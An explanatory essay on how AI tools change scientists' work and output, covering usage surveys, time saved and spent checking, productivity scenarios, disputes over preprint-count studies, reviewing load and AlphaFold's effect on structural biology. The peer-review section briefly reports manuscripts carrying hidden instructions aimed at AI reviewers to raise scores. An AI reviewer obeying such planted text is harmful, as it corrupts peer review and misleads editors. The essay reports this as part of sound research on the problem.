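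Scientists use different AI products for different kinds of work. In OpenAI's data, reading and writing make up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A researcher who reads papers with ChatGPT and runs analyses in Claude Code would look like a reader in one study and a programmer in the other. Among users of Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, ideas and hypotheses account for about 8% of sessions, in line with the share of their time scientists spend on them. The low figure for ideas in Claude Code may therefore reflect the tool more than what scientists want from AI.

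Liao and colleagues studied in more detail how scientists and ChatGPT divide the work on ideas. Scientists exploring a new direction often ask the model to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually bring their own idea and ask the model to criticize or refine it. Models thus already influence which topics people consider. If many researchers get similar suggestions, they may crowd into the same topics, but this would not be visible in records from single users.

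The scientists in Google's survey use specialised models about as much as they use coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the uses of specialised models and language models. Scientists use language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predicting, classifying and generating data. Codreanu and colleagues call the two complements, which in economics usually means that improving one makes the other more valuable. That is plausible here, since somebody has to write code around a protein model and analyse its predictions, but the difference in uses alone does not establish it.

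### Hours saved and hours spent checking

The best-known number from these studies is Google's. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day, and on average they say it saves them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who finishes 40 hours of work in 33 and spends the other seven on more of the same gets 21% more done. Research productivity is falling by about 5% a year across the economy, so a gain of that size would make up for roughly four years of decline.

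That calculation treats all working hours alike. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 36.6% of their time on research tasks, or about 15 hours in a 40-hour week, and the rest on teaching, reviewing other people's work and similar duties. If all seven hours saved by AI came from those duties and went to research, research time would rise by almost half. Each discovery would still take as many hours of research as before, but a university would get more research hours from each scientist.

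Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved are a figure before checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checks keeps five and a quarter hours, and the gain falls from 21% to 15%. Checking would then take about 4% of the working week, which by these scientists' own account is far less than the time AI saves them.

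Scientists check a model's output differently in different fields. A mathematician reads a proof and a programmer reads code, while a biologist may have to test a predicted protein in a living system. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that scientists in health and the life sciences said they spent the highest share of their saved time on validation. In those fields, checking the output often means running an experiment. Some of that work would have been necessary without AI, so the survey may overstate the effort that AI adds there. Codreanu expects people to keep validating results in the short and medium term even if models get very good, because clinical tests, replication and expert judgement are central to science.

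In OpenAI's data, which do not depend on anyone's memory, scientists ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they do so more often when the request needs more scientific expertise. This suggests that models need more supervision on harder work, which also takes the most researcher time. However, the rate does not measure how much time scientists spend checking answers. The chats do not show when a scientist opens the cited paper or reruns the analysis, and some requests for revision are a normal part of writing.

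In Google's survey, about 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The bottleneck model predicts this pattern. The hours spent producing those untested hypotheses have not yet lowered the effort per discovery.

A longer list of ideas could still help a laboratory if the ideas are good, but Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess their quality. Codreanu suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth considering, and hopes that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Those criteria can conflict, since an experiment that would teach a lot may be expensive and unlikely to succeed.

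Automating experiments would address the bottleneck directly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories out of AI models, told Hall that robots can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Most of the survey's respondents also said that AI gives them better access to other disciplines and broadens research agendas, but about half said it encourages safer projects in their own work. Safer projects can reduce the effort needed per paper because fewer of them fail. But if each project also contributes less to scientific progress, the effort needed per unit of progress may not fall.

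### Anthropic's scenarios for research output

Anthropic's researchers also estimated how much more research a field could produce with the same budget. Park notes that they present the results as scenarios that depend on assumptions, not as forecasts. Xinzhiyuan gives the figures by field.

| Scenario | Fields with little physical work | Laboratory and medical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses AI to the limit of its current abilities | Statistics 2.02 times, computer science 1.96, anthropology 1.36, the arts 1.35 | Chemistry 1.41 times |
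| AI does 75% of non-physical work | Computer science about 8 times, statistics 7, economics 6 | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times in statistics, computer science, economics, mathematics, psychology and the humanities | 3 to 4 times in biology, chemistry and materials |

The first scenario is based on the survey, in which scientists rated how much of a task AI could do on a five-step scale from none to full automation. The researchers counted the steps as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the human hours, then used the capability ranking to extend the scale to other tasks. In this scenario, AI could take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%.

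The study assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent $30, and that an agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one hour of human work. Six dollars of AI therefore replaces $95 of labour, which makes AI about 16 times as productive per dollar. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, the simple speed-up formula gives 1.95 when AI takes over 52% of the work at that price, and 1.34 when it takes over 27%. These are very close to the highest and lowest figures in the first scenario. The doubling in statistics and computer science thus comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI can take over about half of the hours, and making today's AI cheaper would hardly change it.

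Fields such as history and the arts also gain little in this scenario, but for a different reason than chemistry. They involve almost no physical work but depend on interpretation, where the study rates AI as weaker.

The second scenario is the hardest to reconstruct. If AI did 75% of all the work in a field at these prices, the formula with σ = 0.5 would give about five times the output, not eight. The study probably assumes that AI does more than three quarters of the tasks it handles best.

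In the third scenario, the price of AI matters most. When AI does everything in a field, output per dollar rises 16-fold because AI is 16 times cheaper than people. If AI's price halved, the gain would be 32-fold. Even a little physical work reduces the gain, so at σ = 0.5, a field with 4% physical work would reach 12.6 times its former output.

In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, physical tasks take 38 to 41% of the hours. If AI leaves 40% of the work unaffected and σ = 0.5, the formula gives a 3.3-fold gain, in line with the study's figure of 3 to 4 times. Halving the price of AI would raise the gain only to 3.9 times, and free AI would raise it to 6.25 times. Laboratory fields could gain more only if robots or simulations replaced some of the physical work.

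The six dollars cover only the agent's running time, because full automation assumes that nobody needs to check its work. If a researcher spends 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of work that AI takes over, that adds about $24, which raises the total to about $30 and shrinks the gain from 16-fold to 3.2-fold. This isn't an extreme case, since nearly half of the people in Google's survey who save time already spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checks. The large gains are possible only if AI can do the work and is reliable enough for people to stop checking it.

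Many of the surveyed scientists think such AI is coming. According to Xinzhiyuan, 38% say that AI already equals top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expect it to by 2030. 40% expect AI to carry out a whole project independently by 2030, and 64% expect this by 2035. Among OpenAI's respondents, 98% expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it lets them finish research tasks faster. They may still differ on the size of the increase, from a slight improvement to a transformation.

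### Selection, self-reports and company data

Usage records show that scientists have taken up language models for analysis, reading and writing, but hardly use them for physical work. The studies broadly agree on this, and the records are good evidence because they track what people do with a product rather than their opinions of AI.

Estimates of the gain are much less reliable. The samples consist largely of people who chose to use AI. OpenAI's scientists had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and Google recruited its respondents through online panels, where, as Hall notes, frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. If the people who benefit most from a tool are the most likely to use it, the average scientist would save less time than the survey suggests. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate. Nobody timed the same work with and without AI, and programmers' experience shows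 that people can misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

The companies also sell the products they study and decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's usage data and Anthropic ran them. Another option is to publish the data, as the research institute Ai2 did when it released an open dataset of over 258,000 queries to its own tools alongside *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026).

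Self-selection is easier to reduce in a survey of a whole institution. In June 2024, two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to report how they used AI. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) analysed 6,215 complete responses from researchers and judged them broadly representative of the two organisations. But the survey is now more than two years old and came before coding agents were in common use.

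These studies have information about effort but not about discoveries, so better samples alone wouldn't show how much effort each discovery takes. A session labelled as data analysis may have led to an important result, an error or a project that the scientist later dropped.

### A randomised trial among social scientists

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from the traits of the people who choose to use it, because people get access at random. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes such a trial, in which researchers receive access to Claude Code. The trial was still running when the company published its first report in May 2026, so that report contains only a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March.

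In that survey, 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. This second share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors, and people with typically male names used them more than twice as often as people with typically female names.

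Users of coding agents reported starting about 10% more empirical projects and posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They did not report submitting more papers to journals. The tools were new and papers take a long time to finish, so submissions may not have had time to rise. Agents may also help more with starting a project than with perfecting a paper. Users may also have been more productive before they had agents, which the trial can test. The survey did not measure the quality of the extra papers.

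Of the respondents, 88% rated AI's effect on the production of publishable papers above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is unsurprising because they had volunteered for a study that offered free access to Claude. They were less confident about its effect on their disciplines, and 70% gave a lower rating when asked whether AI would make the social sciences better or worse.

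## Writing papers with AI: more papers per researcher, and more to review

AI-assisted writing leaves traces in published text, so researchers can look for its effects in millions of papers instead of asking people how much time they save. These studies measure effort per paper and provide much less evidence about effort per validated result or unit of growth.

Writing and communication take about 16% of research time. If AI made all writing instant and changed nothing else, research would be about 1/(1 − 0.16) = 1.19 times as fast if its tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and about 1.42 times as fast if researchers can partly substitute one task for another (σ = 0.5). A larger measured gain would have to come from AI's help with other tasks, a backlog of unwritten results or a fault in the method.

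### Estimating AI's effect from the words in abstracts

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

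To infer who used AI, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. If a later abstract resembled the rewrites closely enough, they flagged it as AI-assisted. They assumed that an author adopted AI in the month of their first flagged abstract. They then counted the preprints adopters posted before and after that month, and used similar authors with no flagged abstracts as a comparison group. They left out the core fields of AI research, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway.

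After researchers adopted AI for writing, their output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the rise was 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. One would expect this difference if AI mainly reduces the effort of writing in a foreign language.

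The extra papers were also harder to judge by their prose. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Editors who used polished writing as a rough sign of careful work can therefore no longer rely on it.

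### A gain that appears without any effect

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that this way of dating adoption produces a rise in output even if AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p. The chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author posts in a month is

1 − (1 − p)^n

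At p = 0.2, this probability is 20% for a month with one paper and 49% for a month with three, so the month of "adoption" tends to be one with more papers than usual.

The lasting bias comes from the month before adoption, which the study used as its baseline. That month cannot contain a flagged paper, because adoption would then have been dated earlier, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall. Later months have no such restriction, so a return to normal output looks like a permanent gain.

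The size of this bias is easy to calculate if papers arrive at random at an average rate of μ a month. Flagged papers then arrive at a rate of pμ and unflagged ones at (1 − p)μ. The month before adoption has only unflagged papers, so its average is (1 − p)μ, while later months average μ. The ratio is

apparent gain = 1 / (1 − p)

At p = 0.2, output seems to rise by 25% even when everyone's actual output is steady. Authors whose output is already growing would add to this bias, because they post more papers for the detector to flag.

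Renault and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. The method found a significant gain in 99.8% of the tests, compared with 4.9% when adoption dates were random. They then rebuilt the original analysis with arXiv data and replaced the signal of AI use with meaningless signals. The percentages below are converted from their logarithmic coefficients.

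| What marked an author as an adopter | Average coefficient | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| AI detector, applied to January 2020–June 2022 | 0.11 | 12% |

The last row covers a period before ChatGPT existed. Renault and colleagues conclude only that a rise of this kind is not evidence that AI affects output, not that AI leaves output unchanged.

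### How much of the gain survives

In August 2026 the original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the bias is real but argue that the meaningless signals overstated it. The bias grows with the share of papers flagged, and those signals flagged papers at different rates from the detector. The signals also tended to pick out prolific authors, who were more likely to be real AI users, and so captured part of any true effect. When random flags and the detector both marked 14.7% of papers, the gain measured with the detector was still about 13% larger. With a stricter definition of AI use, the difference was 20%.

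The reply also includes four tests that avoid the quiet month or build it into the comparison:

- Authors with flagged papers in 2023 posted 17% more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% more under the stricter definition. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. However, this test has no control group, so general growth in submissions may inflate the result.
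- Compared with authors who had posted equally many papers in the same month but had no flagged paper so far, new adopters later posted about 7% more. Some authors in the comparison group adopted AI soon afterwards, which makes the estimate conservative.
- When an author's papers showed more AI use in one quarter, that author tended to post more in the next.
- When the researchers flagged only 0.2% of papers, choosing the most AI-like ones gave an estimate 15% higher than choosing the least AI-like ones.

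A positive association therefore remains on arXiv, but it is probably between 7 and 25%, well below the original 36%. Faster writing alone could produce a gain close to that. The estimates for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule, so they are probably too high as well. As the team says, none of the tests shows that AI caused the gain, because researchers who are expanding their work may also be quicker to try new tools. The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents came into use.

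### Do the extra papers get published?

Preprints don't have to pass peer review, so a rise in preprints might consist of papers that no journal would accept. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) instead studied peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They counted authors as AI users if words typical of AI became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with similar authors who showed no such change.

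AI users published 19% more papers than the researchers they were matched with in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other definitions of AI use gave increases of 52% to 88% for 2025. The gains were largest for early-career researchers and for those in countries whose languages differ most from English.

The average rank of the journals rose by only about 1%. Each author's best placement in a year improved by 5% and the worst fell by 3%, but someone who publishes more papers will have a wider spread anyway. With the number of papers held constant, only the improvement in the best placement remained. So authors seem to have used most of the time they saved to write more papers, which journals of about the same standing accepted.

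A gain of 72% is too large for faster writing alone. Help with code may explain some of it, since by 2025 the gains were somewhat larger in subfields that rely on programming. But Filimonovic and colleagues also infer AI use from published text, and an author who publishes nothing after 2022 cannot show a change in vocabulary, so the group counted as AI users may still be partly selected for publishing more. The figure may also overstate the gain for a whole field, because many journals publish a roughly fixed number of articles. If AI users take places that would have gone to others, the gap between the two groups grows by more than the total number of papers does.

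Total paper counts look less dramatic. *Arin Dube Thread* (Dube, 2026), a summary of the economist's posts from March 2026, shows that neither working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) nor submissions to top economics journals had risen above their earlier trend. Dube argues that language models replace good research assistants but not good ideas, and that economists never lacked assistants. Others replied that preprints on SSRN and arXiv had increased, and that capable agents were only three months old. NBER papers come from a select group of economists who may already have had plenty of help with writing and code, so their output is a poor guide to that of researchers elsewhere. It does suggest that easier writing and coding had not yet removed the main bottleneck for that group.

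*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, but barely grew in mathematics outside Asia. In health and life sciences, it jumped in 2023, which the researchers attribute mostly to recovery from the pandemic.

### More papers on fewer topics?

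More papers bring less progress if researchers crowd into the same questions. The best-known evidence for such crowding is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences used AI as a research method. They found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%.

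Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were 19% smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members. These figures compare different groups of people. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Well-funded laboratories, for instance, may publish more and also adopt new methods sooner.

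To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller area than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, and some were very close together in the space but did not cite each other, which suggests duplicated work. Such duplication lowers λ in the idea production function, so each additional researcher contributes less.

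Of the explanations the study tested, the availability of data fitted best. AI methods need large datasets, so they draw researchers to questions where these exist. But the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science in the past. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, a slightly narrower range among those papers hardly changes the range of science as a whole. This narrowing would matter more if AI methods became the norm.

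The study also provides little evidence about language models. Hao and colleagues date the machine learning era from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022 and generative AI from 2023. Their data end in early 2025, so only about two of the 45 years fall after the release of ChatGPT. Many of the AI papers use older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. The researchers call their results for the generative AI era preliminary.

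Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of narrowing since ChatGPT's release. They measured how much vocabulary differed between randomly chosen pairs of papers. Diversity was flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been declining since well before 2022. In health and life sciences it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about licences, authors' roles and similar matters. Because two random papers share almost no terms, this measure could miss crowding within small specialities. Kusumegi and colleagues even found that authors read more broadly after adopting AI, citing more books and somewhat newer works.

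Other studies of AI as a research method disagree about its effects on originality and quality. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did well mostly by combining known ideas in unusual ways, and less by introducing new concepts. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works up to 2024 and found that AI-based research was concentrated in a few topics. It had more citations but also substantially more retractions in most fields. Research on a few topics can still combine ideas in new ways, and the higher retraction rate could reflect either weaker work or closer scrutiny of papers that attract attention.

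### The load on editors, reviewers and funders

Journal submission records include rejected papers as well as published ones. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* since 2021. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each abstract came from AI, and compared the results with editors' decisions since ChatGPT's release. Submissions rose by 42% between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The number written with little or no AI fell, so AI-assisted papers account for the whole increase.

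| AI text in the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 44% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 39% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 57% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 70% | 3.2% | 32 |

Editors thus handled about four times as many submissions per invitation to revise for heavily AI-written papers as for mostly human-written ones. The true ratio is probably smaller. Nearly a third of the heavily AI-written papers sent to reviewers had neither a rejection nor an invitation in the data, presumably because many were recent. If those papers did as well as the others sent to review, editors would handle about 21 heavily AI-written submissions per invitation instead of 32.

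AI did not necessarily make these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant. Researchers who rely most on AI may already have been writing weaker papers and now submit more of them. Business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts also had a larger rise in AI-assisted submissions. Either way, the journal has more papers to review.

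Other venues face similar growth. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023. If a journal or conference receives more submissions but accepts the same number of papers, the screening effort per accepted paper rises in proportion, unless it screens less carefully.

Some reviewers cope by using AI themselves. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of reviews at Organization Science show some AI involvement. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data, the part of a paper that most needs checking. AI reviews can also invite manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 works, describes manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers and experiments in which authors raised their scores without better evidence. The conference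 AAAI-26 nevertheless tested AI reviews on a large scale. If AI reviews caught errors reliably, they could reduce the effort of checking papers, but Wang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evaluation is still the bottleneck.

Invented references add a new kind of checking, because readers who cannot tell which papers contain them have to check that references exist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 and one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026. This is a tenfold rise, although most papers still contain none.

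Public datasets make it easy to produce formulaic papers. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) searched for papers that link a single factor to a single disease using NHANES, a large American health survey. It found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. With thousands of possible pairs in such a survey, some will look related by chance, and many of the papers did not correct for this. The timing suggests that AI played a part but does not prove it.

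Funders have a similar problem with proposals. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are more likely to win funding but differ less from earlier research. If so, AI helps applicants compete without helping funders find new ideas. Castellacci and colleagues add that a well-written proposal is now weaker evidence of an applicant's ability, so funders must develop other tests or accept more mistakes.

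Institutions have begun to set limits:

- In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original work, as *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026) recounts. The same notice allows each lead researcher six applications a year.
- The National Science Foundation encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI.
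- In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review.
- Some journals require authors to state that they did not use a language model or to explain where they did.

Caps on submissions are likely to reduce the reviewing load more than disclosure rules. Castellacci and colleagues report that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know a model helped. Disclosure therefore puts honest authors at a disadvantage. A cap is easier to enforce, but it restricts researchers who have many good ideas.

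### How more papers can mean more effort per result

The effort behind each validated result depends on three quantities:

effort per validated result = (w + c) / h

Here w is the authors' work per paper, c is the work editors, reviewers and readers do to check it, and h is the share of papers that hold up. AI lowers w, but whether the total falls depends on c and h, which counts of papers per author don't measure.

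Suppose a paper takes 100 days of research and writing and 10 days of checking, and half of all papers hold up. Each validated result then takes 220 days. If authors produce 17% more papers in the same time, research and writing fall to about 85 days per paper, and effort per validated result falls as long as more than 43% of papers hold up. If checking also rises to 20 days per paper, that threshold rises to 48%. A drop from 50% to 45% in the share of papers that hold up would then cancel the whole gain, even though authors would still publish more. If output rose by 72% instead, the share could fall to 36%, even with the extra checking, before effort per validated result increased.

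Nobody has measured how h has changed. The steady journal ranks in the social sciences suggest it has not collapsed among published papers. The results from Organization Science suggest it is lower among heavily AI-written submissions, most of which editors reject. Rejected papers still add work, because authors usually send them to another journal, where editors and perhaps reviewers read them again.

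Publishing more papers may not add proportionally more knowledge, even if they pass review. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises the number of studies but also makes their errors more alike and leads researchers to suppress more null results (findings of no effect). If the errors of n studies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average, relative to that of a single study, is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Ten studies with a correlation of 0.1 therefore give an average about as precise as 5.3 independent studies would. Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to only 4.2, so researchers could double the number of studies and still learn less from them.

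These correlations are invented for the example, and nobody has established how much AI raises them in published research. The concern is plausible because different AI models often make the same mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study that found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that leading models from four companies made in chemistry and physics. In the model, it is therefore best to mix human and AI work, with more use of AI in young fields, where a few more studies add a lot, than in mature ones, which already have plenty of evidence.

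## Biology: from protein structures to approved drugs

Biology has more concrete measures of progress than the number of papers published. Researchers can count the protein structures they have determined, the molecules that attach to a given protein, and the drugs that regulators approve. In 2021, AI made it possible to find a protein's approximate shape with almost no effort, but it has barely changed clinical trials, which take up most of the time between an idea and an approved drug.

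Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and block it or change how it works. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) divide the path to such a drug into four stages. Biologists first establish that a protein is involved in a disease. Chemists then test which molecules bind to it and improve the best ones. Next, researchers study, mostly in animals, how the body processes the candidate and whether it is toxic. Finally, they test it in people. The whole path usually takes 10 to 15 years.

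One example is saquinavir, a treatment for HIV. In 1989 structural biologists published the shape of an enzyme that the virus needs to replicate. Chemists designed molecules to fit its binding site, and US regulators approved the drug in 1995. Going from the enzyme's structure to an approved drug took only six years because regulators had created faster procedures during the AIDS epidemic.

### What a protein structure cost before AlphaFold

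A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but the shape is much harder to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a team copies the gene, gets cells to produce the protein, purifies it and grows it into crystals. The team then fires X-rays at the crystals and uses the pattern of scattered rays to work out the positions of the atoms.

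Determining a single protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that worked on determining structures in bulk from 2000 to 2017, succeeded for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, at $66,000 to $138,000 per finished structure. After five decades, laboratories had determined about 130,000 distinct structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

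Since 1994, computational biologists have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and the organisers score each prediction by how many amino acids are close to the right place. Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level at which the assessors treat a prediction as equal to an experimentally determined structure. AlphaFold 2 compares the sequences of related proteins in many organisms and uses statistical patterns in them to infer which amino acids probably lie close together. It can therefore predict a structure well even when no close relative of the protein has a known one.

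In July 2021 DeepMind released a free database of 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Biologists could now get a first look at a protein's shape by downloading a prediction instead of spending six figures.

Training AlphaFold 2 was also cheap. The newsletter writer couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, estimates that it would cost about $80,000 at 2026 cloud prices, less than a typical experimental structure costs. That figure excludes the researchers' salaries, the versions they discarded, and the experimental structures the model learned from. At $100,000 each, producing 130,000 of those structures again would cost about $13 billion. A field without a similar stock of results could not copy the method so cheaply.

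### Structural biologists kept running experiments

The number of experimental structures produced per quarter stayed level or rose slightly after July 2021, which suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where scientists have to deposit a structure before they can publish it. They left out near-identical batches and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. The number of papers also stayed level or rose slightly, including those in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Over 60% of the structures at the end of the period were based on data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

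This may be partly habit. Hill and Stein point out that experts, many of them tenured, may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do even if it is no longer worth the money. But there are scientific reasons too. A comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default state, while a drug designer often needs to know its shape with a particular molecule attached.

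A later version of Hill and Stein's paper adds a survey that asked structural biologists whether they trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Of those surveyed, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?* reports these results. The newsletter, from the North Carolina branch of an American professors' association, is openly hostile to AI companies, but it quotes the figures directly from the paper.

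Predicted structures have made some experiments easier. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, so crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence. Crystallographers can now start from a predicted structure instead. Before AlphaFold 2, just under half of crystal structures with no similar predecessor at all were solved using molecular replacement, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting models reported for proteins without a close relative, compared with about 10% for other proteins. Proteins without a close relative benefited most, but they made up only 13% of the structures in the sample.

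The survey also gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. If the number of biologists and the number of structures both stayed about the same, each structure takes about 15% less time than before. That is a small saving for a tool that predicts the same kind of structure with almost no effort, but it makes sense if biologists still want experimental structures, which require them to produce, purify and crystallise the protein.

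### Did they change what they study?

Mohnen and Gans measured the share of amino acids that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence in each of 530,495 proteins. They compared how the number of experimental structures changed after the release for proteins with high and low shares, allowing for different trends depending on how well scientists already knew each protein. For proteins with a share of 100%, the rate of new structures rose by 41%, and the rate of follow-up structures on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that laboratories produced were closer to known proteins than before.

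Experimental structures that show a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule also became more common, while those from new protein families or with new folds became rarer. Mohnen and Gans see a risk for later AI models, which will learn from the data laboratories produce now. A laboratory that solves the structure of an unfamiliar protein helps those models but gets little of the benefit, so laboratories have too little reason to do this work.

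The 41% rise can be consistent with the flat total in Hill and Stein's data, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. If laboratories moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, a gap would open between the two groups even with no change in the total. The figure therefore does not mean that AlphaFold 2 made structural biology 41% more productive.

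But such a move should also have raised the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories study, and Hill and Stein found that the score fell slightly, by one point. They also report that Jerry Qian found the opposite shift in a 2026 working paper. Within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists turned away from those that AlphaFold 2 predicts very well, especially if few other researchers needed the structures. Both results may hold if a good prediction removes the reason for a routine first structure but makes a detailed follow-up easier. Which effect is larger would then depend on the proteins compared. Both studies found that experimental work did not shrink, but it remains unclear how much of it shifted to different proteins.

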